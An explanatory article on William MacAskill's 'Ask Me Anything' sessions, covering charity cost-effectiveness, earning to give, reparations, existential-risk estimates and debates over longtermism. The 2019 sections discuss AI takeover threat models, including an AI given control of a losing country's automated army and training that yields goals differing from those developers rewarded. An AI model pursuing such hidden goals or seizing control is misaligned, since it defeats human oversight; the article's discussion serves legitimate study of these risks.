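# William MacAskill's "Ask Me Anything" sessions on the EA Forum and Reddit

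## What the sessions are, and the 2015 Reddit answers on charity and causes

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reason to do the most good one can, and the movement of people pursuing it. Several times since 2015 he has held an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), an online thread where anyone can post questions and he answers in writing. The discussion site Reddit made the format popular. MacAskill's answers cover topics from which charity deserves $10,000 to how likely a catastrophe is this century, and some of them changed a good deal between sessions.

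MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. His website lists the organisations he helped to found: Giving What We Can (2009), whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities; 80,000 Hours (2011), which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism (2012); the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford (2017); and more recently Forethought, where he now works on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The effective altruism movement got its name from a December 2011 vote, which chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the name of an umbrella body for the first two organisations. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, nobody planned for the phrase to catch on more widely.

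Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; a strong version makes it the top priority. MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* (2022) argues for the weaker version. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value. Both ideas matter much more in the later sessions than in the first.

The sessions are these:

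- **August 2015, Reddit.** MacAskill took questions in the week that *Doing Good Better*, his introduction to effective altruism, came out.
- **August 2019, EA Forum.** The Forum is the movement's main public discussion site, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. MacAskill was then preparing a book on longtermism.
- **August 2022, EA Forum.** He opened this thread on the day *What We Owe The Future* appeared.
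- **March 2025, EA Forum.** This was a two-hour written symposium with five invited guests, MacAskill among them, on whether to work on preventing extinction or on making the future better. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, asked Forum users to post their questions in advance.

Readers choose the subjects of an AMA, so the space a topic takes up reflects their interests more than MacAskill's priorities. He also answered quickly. The Reddit thread drew 251 comments, and MacAskill wrote 35 responses on what he called his day off after a conference, several of them second or third replies to the same person. In *Ask Me Anything!*, MacAskill (2019) apologised in advance for the questions he would not get to, and asked readers to treat his list of changed opinions as things he had "casually said in conversation". In 2022 he set aside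 a couple of hours. His silence on a question therefore means very little, and a number in an answer is often a first guess. But readers often got answers that a cautious author would leave out of a book, such as a probability for superintelligence.

### Where to give, and whether to earn in order to give

The Reddit session was mostly about money and careers. In *IamA co-founder of two non-profits with over $400 million in lifetime pledges*, MacAskill introduced himself as someone who gave away everything he earned above $35,000 a year. One of the most upvoted questions came from a reader with $10,000 who wanted to save lives directly. MacAskill recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a life this way cost about $3,400, so the money would save about three. He called this a best guess, and edited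 his answer to correct a wrong figure he had first posted.

Saving a life costs more now. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for its 2022–2024 grants to the same charity, so $10,000 saves a little under two lives. The newest large grant looks more cost-effective. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. Malaria kills an unusually large share of young children there, so each net is expected to save more lives. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation, which explains some of the rise since 2015.

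The questioner had set saving lives directly as the goal, so the answer alone does not show that MacAskill ranked malaria above every other cause. But when another reader asked for his favourite charities without that condition, all five he named worked on global health or poverty: GiveDirectly, the Against Malaria Foundation, two deworming programmes and Project Healthy Children. He suggested choosing among charities by asking how cost-effective the programme is, how well the organisation is run, and whether it can put more money to use.

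A sceptical reader asked whether a hungry American deserves less than a hungry Nigerian. MacAskill said they deserve the same, but that a donor can do about 100 times as much for people in the poorest countries. He multiplied 40, for how many times richer Americans are, by 2.5, for how many times further money goes in poor countries. This calculation depends on two assumptions he did not state. The value of extra consumption must fall in proportion to how much a person already consumes, and the fortyfold gap must be in what people can buy. If the gap were in incomes not adjusted for prices, he would have counted the price difference twice. Even if the true multiple were a third as large, giving abroad would still do more good. MacAskill saw no conflict in an Indian effective altruist choosing to help the poor in India.

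The comparison rests on a more general idea, which MacAskill called cause-neutrality in *Doing Good Better*, a question session that same year on the product-launch site Product Hunt. It means being willing to work on any cause and to change one's mind about which. People who care about effectiveness usually pick a cause out of personal passion and then look for the best programme within it. MacAskill objected that the choice of cause can matter more than anything that comes after. He thought even the best programmes against poverty in the United States did far less good than the best ones against extreme poverty, so someone who starts with the wrong cause could lose most of their impact.

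Effective altruists had become known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Asked what share of the movement should do this, MacAskill said about 15%, lower than he had recommended until recently. One reason was that EA organisations generally reported a shortage of talented people rather than of money. The other was that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, planned to spend most of its billions over the next few decades, and other very large foundations seemed likely to follow. That would further increase the need for people who could work out how to spend the money.

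The second reason has held up well in the case of Good Ventures. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced money that brings the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. A single salary, even a banker's, looks small beside that. It is less clear that anyone could have derived 15%, rather than 5% or 30%, from these considerations, and MacAskill did not try to in the thread.

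### Animals

A reader asked how best to reduce the harm of factory farming. MacAskill endorsed the charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators, which he had helped to set up. These then included Mercy for Animals and the Humane League. But he thought policy change for caged hens in the United States was "plausibly even more effective", though he gave no estimate, and pointed to the farm animal campaign of the Humane Society of the United States. Elsewhere in the thread he named factory farming and catastrophic risks from new technologies as the two biggest negatives of human progress, which he otherwise thought astounding.

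His most upvoted answer was to a joke question about whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses. He chose the horses, because his best guess was that the experiences of different animals should be weighted by the logarithm of their neural mass. A logarithm grows slowly, so a brain a thousand times heavier counts for only a little more, and a hundred small animals easily outweigh one big one. The rule can't be taken literally, because the logarithm of a mass depends on the unit. In grams, any brain lighter than one gram gets a negative weight, so an insect would count against the total. But the rule works for this question as a rough approximation in which brain size matters, but much less than proportionally.

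### Reparations and inherited wealth

The most philosophical exchange began when a reader asked whether Western countries should pay reparations for conquest and pillage. MacAskill said he would really like the argument to work, since it would be one more reason to redistribute money globally, but he did not think it quite did. Spelled out, his reasoning is:

1. Reparations compensate people for harm that someone did to them.
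2. An act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Colonialism changed so much that, without it, different people would now live in poor countries.
4. The people in poverty who exist today therefore would not have been better off without colonialism. They would not have existed.
5. So colonialism did not harm them, and the case for paying them reparations fails.

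MacAskill stated the third step and the conclusion, and said that the argument for reparations depends on the claim of harm. He took the second step for granted. Philosophers call this issue the non-identity problem. It is most closely associated with Derek Parfit, whom MacAskill named in the Product Hunt session as one of the thinkers he most admired.

The weak point is probably the first step. Colonial powers certainly harmed the people they robbed. If those people had a claim to compensation that nobody ever paid, their descendants might inherit it, as they might inherit the right to collect an unpaid loan, even though they would not exist without the crime. Some harms also continued after people now living were born, and the non-identity problem does not apply to those. No one in the thread raised either objection with him.

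He argued instead that people in rich countries have no just claim to most of what they earn. About 80% of their lifetime earnings, by his figure, depends on infrastructure and resources that they inherited, which were built up from the fruits of injustice. He compared these earners to someone who finds a briefcase of money that fell out of a getaway car. The finder cannot give it back, and the right thing to do is to spend it on whatever does the most good.

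This version avoids the original difficulty because it concerns what the rich are entitled to keep and doesn't require that anyone alive today was harmed. But it depends heavily on the money being impossible to return. If the victims' descendants do have an inherited claim, the money can be returned, at least roughly, and should go to them even where it would do more good elsewhere. In practice, the two recommendations would often send money to the same places. MacAskill thought rich countries should redistribute as much as they could without compromising sustainable long-term growth in the world economy. He did not know what percentage that was, but bet that it was more than 0.7%, the United Nations target for aid as a share of national income.

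### AI as one risk among several

AI came up when a reader asked which areas of philanthropy were the most "exotic", with a very low chance of success and a very high reward. MacAskill answered with global catastrophic risks, especially those from new technology, and gave biotechnology, AI and geoengineering as examples. He said all three had great positive potential but also "some small risks of being civilisation-ending", so it was worth thinking hard about how to reduce the dangers while keeping the benefits. He did not single out AI, and in another answer he used nuclear war as his example of a technological catastrophe.

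A second exchange is somewhat hard to reconcile with the first. Asked for probabilities, MacAskill put the chance of superintelligent AGI within two centuries at about 75%, "but very uncertain", and the chance of it becoming a singleton, an agent that controls the future of humanity, at about 20%, "but extremely uncertain". It is unclear whether the 20% already assumes that superintelligence arrives. If it does, the overall figure is about 15%. A singleton might govern well, so he could consistently believe in a sizeable chance of AI control and a small chance of AI catastrophe. Still, someone who sees a 15% or 20% chance of an AI controlling the future has a reason to put AI well ahead of geoengineering, and in 2015 he did not. By 2019 he had become much less worried about existential risk in general.

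His approach to long shots may be part of the explanation. The same reader asked how to choose between a small chance of an enormous benefit and a good chance of a large one. MacAskill said he was much happier with low-probability bets when several independent arguments, from different models or worldviews, supported them than when only one did.

Another reader asked whether the "weird" strand of the movement, concerned with existential risk and friendly AI, could continue to coexist with the people who were "actually helping suffering people". The reader had seen more and more belittling of people who did not share the concern about existential risk. MacAskill called any belittling "a real shame" and said that judgments that one cause is better than another are always provisional. He thought the two camps could coexist, given a culture of openness, humility and respect, because they shared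 the aim of doing the most good, whatever that turned out to be.

Eleven years later, both halves of the movement remain, but the public mainly sees one. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that the movement is now known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, though its money has saved about 340,000 lives through GiveWell and many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that prediction. MacAskill had been asked about friction inside the movement, and he did not consider that outsiders might come to equate the whole movement with one half of it.

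### Differences from the movement and from Peter Singer

When asked where he differed most from other effective altruists, MacAskill said he put more weight on "unknown unknowns". He thought people have no idea yet how to do the most good, so they should do much more research and build general-purpose skills and resources to use once they understand things better. This fits his career advice in the thread, which was often to learn something useful first and choose a cause later. It fits less well with telling people to donate to malaria nets today, unless the nets are seen as a sound default while the research goes on. He also said he was more sympathetic than many to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths just as there are scientific truths.

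Another reader asked MacAskill which of Peter Singer's positions he rejected. Singer is the utilitarian philosopher whose writing on animals and global poverty drew MacAskill into philosophy. MacAskill's whole answer on Reddit was that infanticide was "the obvious one". Singer has argued that killing a severely disabled newborn can be permissible.

MacAskill went further when someone asked the same question on Product Hunt. Singer had historically leaned towards the view that a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied, while MacAskill leaned towards the view that it goes well when it contains positive experiences. Singer had thought of moral statements as something like expressions of desire, and MacAskill thought of them as attempts to state facts. He had heard that Singer had recently been moving towards his position on both. The biggest difference was over utilitarianism,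 the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. MacAskill found the arguments for it very strong but did not live by it. He held, following his doctoral thesis, that people should give some weight to each moral view in which they have some confidence and act on the best compromise between them. On that approach, people have strong obligations to help others but should not kill one person to save a greater number.

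## The 2019 session: why MacAskill lowered the odds of catastrophe and of an AI takeoff

Four years after the Reddit thread, MacAskill held his first session on the EA Forum, where a reader asked what he had changed his mind about recently. Among many changes, he had lowered his estimate of the total existential risk this century from around 20% to below 1%. He had also come to doubt that AI would cause a "takeoff", a shift to much faster economic growth. These were casual remarks, and he said he wouldn't be surprised to change many of these views again soon, as he later did on AI.

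He put the chance of a medium or fast takeoff in the next century below 10%, giving the example of AI making world GDP double within six months. At the current growth rate of a few percent a year, doubling takes about two decades. If AI made the world economy double every five years, growth would be faster than ever before but still far slower than in his example. He thought slower takeoffs had also become less likely, but put no number on them in the thread.

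MacAskill had become more worried about a war between great powers in his lifetime. He said this was because of how often such wars have happened in the past, not because of recent events. He explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Great powers had gone about 70 years without fighting each other directly, which is unusual but not extremely so, and he saw no downward trend in the historical rate of deaths in war. The long peace might come from luck, or from American dominance, which he expected to fade this century.

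MacAskill also explained in the interview why his estimate of existential risk fell so far. He had taken the 20% from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, who was about to publish a book on existential risk. When MacAskill started work on his own book, he decided to form his own view. So the drop mostly reflects his disagreement with Ord, not new evidence that the world was twenty times safer.

### Why he expected AI to be gradual and safe

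A user called "nonn" asked for the reasons behind the new figure. MacAskill began with the difficulty of predicting the future. He said the best method for short-range forecasts is the outside view, which means assuming that things will go as they did in similar cases and adjusting a little for what is special about this one. He wanted to forecast the next century the same way. He had seen almost no evidence that anyone could predict the distant future well, though he granted there was no great evidence that they couldn't.

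The results of this method depend on how far back one looks. Over the past 10,000 years, growth seems to have sped up sharply twice, with farming and with industry. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued from that record that the chance of another speed-up within a century was certainly above 10%. MacAskill gave a similar estimate of about 10% in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. He went no higher because he thought the earlier speed-ups had depended on things like climate, culture and institutions, and not on how much the economy had already grown. As a more surprising example of the power of culture, he said in the thread that humans could have bred themselves for greater intelligence thousands of years ago, but taboos and incentives had stopped them. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that people hadn't really known enough about inheritance to do this.

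For AI, the outside view led him to expect gradual progress. Machines often go from far below human level to far above it on a single task in a few years. Moving from one kind of task to another, such as from chess to Go, takes much longer because some tasks are orders of magnitude harder to automate. He also expected AI systems to stay narrow, because people rarely build general-purpose tools, and the ones they do build, such as the Swiss army knife, are worse at each job than specialised tools. Self-driving cars, his example of a somewhat more general system, were improving slowly and had trouble with unusual situations.

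The Swiss army knife is probably the weakest part of the argument. Its blades are poor because they share a small handle. A system that learns may not face this trade-off, since what it learns from one task can help with another, and the leading AI models have since turned out to be general-purpose. nonn argued that specific evidence can justify departing from the outside view. For a century picked at random, nonn would also have put the chance of AGI below 5%. But someone living just before the industrial revolution, who could see productive farms, affordable engines and stable markets, should have put the chance of that revolution above 20%. nonn thought AI was now showing similar signs, such as computers approaching the scale of the brain.

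MacAskill next argued that new technology is safe by default. He asked readers to imagine that the arms company BAE Systems decides to build a new type of bomb. The company knows that a badly designed version would kill everyone who works there, including the board, and their families, because critics have argued this in the media. He put the chance of BAE blowing itself up below 1%, and probably below 0.1%, even in a race with its competitor Lockheed Martin. Because people really want to avoid dying, he thought preventing an AI catastrophe was worth trillions of dollars to the United States alone. A rough calculation supports this. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 3 million of 300 million Americans. At about $10 million per life, roughly the value that US agencies use, that is worth $30 trillion.

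It doesn't follow that anyone will spend the money. The bomb story also depends on one company making the decision and judging the danger correctly. If ten companies could build the bomb and they disagree about the risk, the most optimistic one will probably build it first, and everyone else will bear the consequences. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, brought up nuclear weapons, whose buildup the United States arguably should have done more to prevent, both at home and abroad. MacAskill himself made an exception for war. He attributed about 90% of existential risk to wartime, when countries act strongly against their own interests. The most believable AI takeover scenario he could think of was one in which a country losing a war hands control of its automated army to an AI.

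Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend), objected that the bomb argument works only for dangers that most people care about. People will do a lot to stay alive, but may do very little to stop AI from gradually pushing civilisation's values in a bad direction. If the familiar dangers are small in comparison, Dai said, longtermists should focus more on the ones most people don't care about. MacAskill agreed that values and the direction of society were a concern, and thought work on AI was plausibly a good way to influence them.

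In a later edit he added that he was not simply ignoring the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe, which come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their scenario, an AI quickly improves itself far beyond human level, and its goals then determine the future. MacAskill now found the case for such a sudden jump much less compelling. He also thought that the arguments, which predate the boom in deep learning, were hard to fit to actual progress in the field. In the older story, he explained in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, a very powerful agent receives a command and takes it literally. In deep learning, developers start with a weak system and make it smarter step by step, so they can watch how it behaves and switch it off if something goes wrong. Such systems had also become quite good at fuzzy concepts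 like "cat".

A user called "ofer" thought deep learning did not weaken Bostrom's case. If it produces powerful models that optimise a given objective extremely well, the main arguments of *Superintelligence* still apply. If it produces powerful models that don't, ofer thought the risk might be even more severe. MacAskill did not reply. The first point is a good one, because watching a system in training helps only if the bad behaviour appears while the system is still weak enough to stop. The second needs more argument than ofer gave it. In the interview MacAskill accepted that there were newer arguments, including the worry that training might give a system goals that differ from the ones its developers rewarded. But he wanted more than a few blog posts before he would change his estimate much.

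### Can anyone be 99% sure?

nonn pointed out that a risk below 1% means more than 99% confidence that no existential catastrophe will happen this century. This requires near-certainty that AGI won't arrive, or that it will go well if it does, or a good deal of confidence in both. nonn found all of these somewhat implausible. Tobias Baumann, who largely agreed with MacAskill, did not think the view was extreme. Events as transformative as the industrial revolution are very rare, so he thought it reasonable to start with less than 10% for an AI takeoff this century and wait for evidence.

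Baumann also split the risk of extinction from transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) into the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. If the total is below 1%, the chance of extinction given arrival must be below 10% if the chance of arrival is 10%, and below 2% if the chance of arrival is 50%. Someone who expects transformative AI this century and puts the total below 1% must therefore be very confident that it won't cause extinction.

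MacAskill did not want to put numbers on the two parts, in case he became anchored to them. He said it was very likely that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and also very likely that it would not cause extinction if it did. He considered neither much likelier than the other. If the two are equally likely, each must have a probability above 90%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. This fits his estimate for takeoff. But unless he was well above 90% on both, this leaves almost no risk from pandemics, nuclear war and everything else.

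The figure also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. nonn included futures in which humanity survives but gets stuck with seriously flawed values. By that standard, MacAskill's estimate should have been far higher than 1%. In the interview he said he expected the future to be good, but to achieve close to none of the value of the best possible future, because the best future is a very narrow target. So his figure makes most sense as the risk of extinction or something similarly drastic.

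Another reader asked how far experts shared these views. MacAskill said he was clearly much more optimistic than researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. But he did not move all the way to their view, because he thought people who already worried about such risks were more likely to work there. He expected that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range predictions, would be closer to his view than to the institute's after hearing all the arguments, and said he would change his view if they weren't. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance that at least 95% of people would be dead by 2100 was 0.5%.

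In March 2020 a user called Linch questioned this evidence. One comment by Linch, which Linch called "not-very-informative", had moved the median forecast on a Metaculus question about a climate catastrophe from 24% to 10%. This suggested that the forecasters hadn't thought about the question very carefully. Linch was also unimpressed by superforecasters' early reasoning about COVID-19, in which some took China's low death toll as a sign of what would happen elsewhere.

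MacAskill's guess about superforecasters turned out to be roughly right. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament that brought superforecasters together with experts on the various risks. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. These results give some support to MacAskill's position, but they can't settle Linch's objection that skill at short-range questions may not carry over to questions like these.

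### Why AI work still mattered, and who should do it

Baumann assumed that MacAskill must now be more sceptical about AI safety as the default choice for longtermists. MacAskill answered that work on AI was still "ultra-important". He said that in one sense it makes no difference whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because society is doing far too little in either case. He compared this to arguing over whether a carbon tax should be $50 or $200 when the actual tax is far below both. The point holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because in 2019 a 1% chance of everyone dying meant about 77 million expected deaths.

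It holds less well for people dividing up a fixed budget, since a twentyfold difference in risk can easily change what they should fund first. MacAskill accepted this. He said that for longtermists, the lower figure made other options more competitive, especially investing for the long term by saving money or building a movement. He also mentioned research on longtermist questions and broader work such as preventing war and improving governance. Baumann had already noted that many other people do this broader work, so it is hard to get much leverage.

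Dai asked why so few professional philosophers worked on alignment, as he could name only Bostrom and one PhD student. MacAskill said he had no great answer. He said that there aren't many philosophers, that most already have research projects, and that those in effective altruism tended to find global priorities research a better fit. He also guessed that philosophers were not convinced by "agent foundations", a theoretical approach to AI safety that studies idealised agents, and felt they would need a year of machine learning before they could contribute to other alignment work.

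Dai suspected that many philosophers didn't know they could help, and wrote a list of open questions, which Dai (2019) also posted as *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. MacAskill replied that philosophers were already working on quite a few of them, such as decision theory and infinite ethics. Dai answered that decision theorists tend to look for the theory that best fits intuitions about how humans should choose, while for alignment it is more useful to ask what would happen if an AI followed a given theory, and whether people would like the result. MacAskill agreed that there was a lot to do on that question.

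Dai had complained that 80,000 Hours was steering philosophers towards journalism and technology policy, where their training gives them no obvious advantage. After this exchange, MacAskill emailed Arden Koehler, the main author of that advice, who then added more places where philosophers could work on AI.

### The debate over the most influential time in history

In his list of changed views, MacAskill also wrote that the present was much less likely to be a uniquely influential time than he had thought. He promised a blog post on this and published it in September as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). There he calls one time more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give extra resources, for immediate use, to a fellow longtermist living in the first time than to one living in the second. A time's influence therefore depends partly on whether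 people know enough to use their opportunities. A century in which the whole future is at stake, but nobody understands how to affect it, would not be especially influential.

The main argument starts with a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the evidence. Stars may keep forming for another trillion years. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, its expected future is at least a million centuries, so the prior that this century is the most influential is 1 in a million. Later centuries may matter less, so MacAskill also considered only the first tenth of those million centuries, which gives 1 in 100,000.

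He then asked how strong the evidence was. People in many past centuries could have believed that they were living at the decisive moment, for instance during the Reformation or the world wars. He guessed that the apparent evidence for such a belief was about 100 times more likely if the belief was true than if it was false, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the belief was true. By comparison, a randomised trial result that just reaches statistical significance is only about 3 times more likely if the hypothesis being tested is true. After allowing for general facts such as how early in history people live today and how fast the economy is growing, he settled on 0.1% to 1%, and called the range very made-up and unstable.

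Ord replied that the result depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once, so he thought the prior should favour early centuries. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a variant of the rule that halves this. He also thought it better to count people than centuries. About one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance becomes 5%, or 2.5% on the variant.

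The table applies MacAskill's guess about the evidence, a factor of 100, to each of these priors. Ord did not do this calculation and said only that the evidence could easily push the probability above 10%.

| Prior | Basis | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | MacAskill, all expected centuries | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, first tenth only | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Ord, centuries, preferred variant | 2.4% |
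| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, centuries | 4.8% |
| 1 in 40 | Ord, people, preferred variant | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, people | 84% |

MacAskill answered that he and Ord were estimating different things. Ord's rule gives the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill was asking whether this century is the most influential of all. He thought Laplace's rule gives absurd results for that question. The first person ever to live would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were still to come. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. The results also depend heavily on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

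Ord said he would not use the rule for things like strength when the total population is known, which answers the first two complaints but not really the third. He also thought MacAskill's prior proved too much, because it seemed to imply that extinction in the next century was almost impossible. Yet the assumption behind the prior, a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction within a hundred years.

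MacAskill later said he had stated the prior badly. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he restricts the claim to worlds with a vast future: people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. This version largely avoids Ord's last objection, because it leaves out worlds where humanity soon dies out. For the same reason, it gives little direct support to the estimate that existential risk is below 1%. It mainly bears on whether longtermists should spend resources now or save them for later.

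Even on that question, a low probability may not justify waiting. Greg Lewis, another commenter, argued that people this sceptical might never become more than 1% confident that they were living at the crucial time. If they always saved their resources for later, they would still be saving after it had passed. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill agreed that nobody needs to be confident before acting, but thought that longtermists who are 1% confident should spend some of their resources now and save the rest.

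## The 2019 session: doubts about longtermism and about deference among effective altruists

By 2019 MacAskill had also changed several of his opinions about how to improve the long-run future. He had become more interested in trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing extinction. He was much more sceptical that anyone yet knows how to influence the distant future, and thought it more likely than before that effective altruists in 50 years would consider those of 2019 badly mistaken. He wanted to work more on giving other people the right incentives, for instance through intergovernmental institutions, the design of a world government or space law. He had also become much more sympathetic to giving money later, perhaps much later.

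He later helped develop a case for waiting. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggest that a country could set up a fund that pays out only when a good enough opportunity to benefit the far future arises. Risky investments such as stocks and housing returned about 7% a year after inflation from 1870 to 2015. At that rate, $1 grows to about $870 in a century, so even a 90% chance that some future government misuses the fund leaves an expected $87. But they expect substantially lower returns in future, and at 3% the same calculation leaves less than $2. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if later donors found much better things to spend the money on.

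MacAskill had also changed his mind on two more philosophical questions. He no longer believed in naturalism, by which he meant the view that everything that exists is in space and time. He now thought that numbers and properties exist too. He also probably had a "pretty different take" on moral uncertainty from the one in his doctoral thesis, which recommends a compromise between moral views. He had not fully worked out this new view and didn't expect it to make much practical difference. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book with Toby Ord and Krister Bykvist that defends much the same approach as the thesis, had not yet come out.

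### Reasons not to put everything into longtermism

A reader asked for the best case against the movement's focus on longtermism. MacAskill said it was far from obvious how much of the movement's effort should go to longtermism, even from a longtermist's perspective, and gave four reasons for doubt:

1. Longtermism may be wrong.
2. The movement may need a lot of short-run successes to have long-run influence.
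3. Longtermism may be too many steps away from common sense, so more people might come to it through a movement that focused on short-term wins.
4. There may not be enough for longtermists to do yet, and a push for the idea might work better at some later time.

A convinced longtermist could accept everything on this list except the first item. The worry about having too little to do is also weaker than it looks, because longtermists can fund research or save money for later. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* makes this point against people who think we can't affect the far future. They would have to show both that nothing society can do now makes a real difference to it and that no better option will ever turn up. Still, a fund and a few research institutes would not need a whole movement behind them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out this gap between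 the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive form, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

Michael Plant, another philosopher in the movement, asked whether MacAskill wanted the movement to work almost exclusively on longtermist issues. If not, Plant saw a tension with advocating strong longtermism. MacAskill replied that he was not certain of longtermism, and that a diversity of causes was good even on longtermist grounds. He argued that diversity helps prevent groupthink, that successes in one area carry over to others, and that a bigger movement has economies of scale. He also thought the usual division into poverty, animals and existential risk was partly a historical accident, and wanted more people to work outside it.

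This answers the charge of inconsistency, because strong longtermism is a claim about what makes an option best, and a mixed movement could be best by that standard. But the longtermist case for work on poverty and animals then depends on side effects, which might justify only a small share of the movement's resources. MacAskill's uncertainty about longtermism probably supports a larger share.

On climate change, MacAskill gave different advice about donations and careers. An anonymous reader asked whether effective altruists neglected the subject, and he said the movement could seem "anti" climate work, which he considered a problem. He attributed this partly to people proposing climate work as a way to help the global poor, when he thought bednets helped them more, and partly to exaggerated claims, such as that climate change will directly kill everyone. He guessed that the standard advice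 for donors was about right, with those focused on the near term giving to global health and longtermists giving to AI, biological risks or something similar. He accepted that someone might have other moral reasons to offset their own lifetime emissions.

He thought the answer was much less clear for careers, because neglectedness works very differently for labour. His examples were devising a politically feasible carbon tax and working on nuclear policy or intergovernmental schemes like REDD+, which aims to reduce deforestation. He did not explain why neglectedness works differently, but one possible reason is that an extra donation joins a large pool of climate money, while very few people could devise such a tax. He also thought longtermists should welcome the public's growing concern for future generations and show how it extends to other issues.

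### Jane's job at DeepMind

When asked for the best argument against strong longtermism, MacAskill chose cluelessness, the worry that we cannot tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. He said there are thousands of considerations for and against any action. The standard response is to weigh them using best-guess credences (degrees of belief stated as probabilities), but people's credences may not be fine-grained enough for that.

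Carl Shulman thought people often exaggerate this problem. In his view, they claim that thousands of other risks are as plausible as the one under discussion but never name them, and anyone who seriously tries to list them finds a manageable number. MacAskill agreed that few longtermist causes plausibly rivalled work on AI and biological risks, but he had meant something else and gave an example.

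Jane is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is confident that speeding up AI development is bad, but unsure whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence that it would speed AI up is imprecise, meaning that it is the whole range from 40% to 60% rather than a single number. Suppose speeding AI up does one unit of harm and slowing it down does one unit of good. If *p* is the probability that the job speeds AI up, its expected value is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. This is +0.2 at 40% and −0.2 at 60%.

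MacAskill then applied a "Liberal" decision rule, under which an action is permissible if at least one credence in the range permits it. Jane may take the job, because it looks good at 40%, or refuse it, because it looks bad at 60%. Almost every serious option has similarly unclear long-run effects, so a longtermist with imprecise credences who follows this rule is permitted to do almost anything.

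Someone who wants to act on near-term benefits needs a reason to count the clearly good part of an action and ignore the rest. MacAskill thought this would be hard to justify in theory, though it matches how people think. He suggested a "pseudodominance" principle that would allow it. Under this principle, one should choose *x* over *y* if there is some period in which *x* does more expected good than *y* on every credence in the range, and no period in which *y* does more than *x* on every credence.

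Suppose Jane's job would also do 0.01 units of certain good in its first year. Its total expected value now runs from −0.19 to +0.21, so under the Liberal rule she may still choose either way. Under Pseudodominance she should take the job, as long as there is no period in which refusing is clearly better. A tiny clear benefit therefore decides the matter, although the unclear effects could be 20 times as large. People who find this absurd will reject the principle, but its supporters want this result.

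Shulman replied that 40% to 60% was an "awfully (in)convenient interval", because it is the only range of that width that averages to 50%, which would mean no expected effect. He also rejected imprecise credences in general, because rounding off credences throws away information and leads to worse predictions and decisions. He cited data from Jeffrey Friedman's *War and Chance*, a book on uncertainty in international politics. The losses are larger for questions with several parts, since each part carries some information.

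The point about symmetry depends on the more general one. If Jane's range were 35% to 55%, the average would favour the job, but the Liberal rule doesn't use the average. The job would look good at 35% and bad at 55%, so the rule would still let her take it or turn it down. The case for precision is more serious, but the best evidence for it comes from forecasts that someone can later check. Jane might eventually learn whether safety teams speed up AI, but no one will be able to check her forecast of whether she would make the distant future better. MacAskill did not reply to these points.

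### Later arguments about imprecise credences

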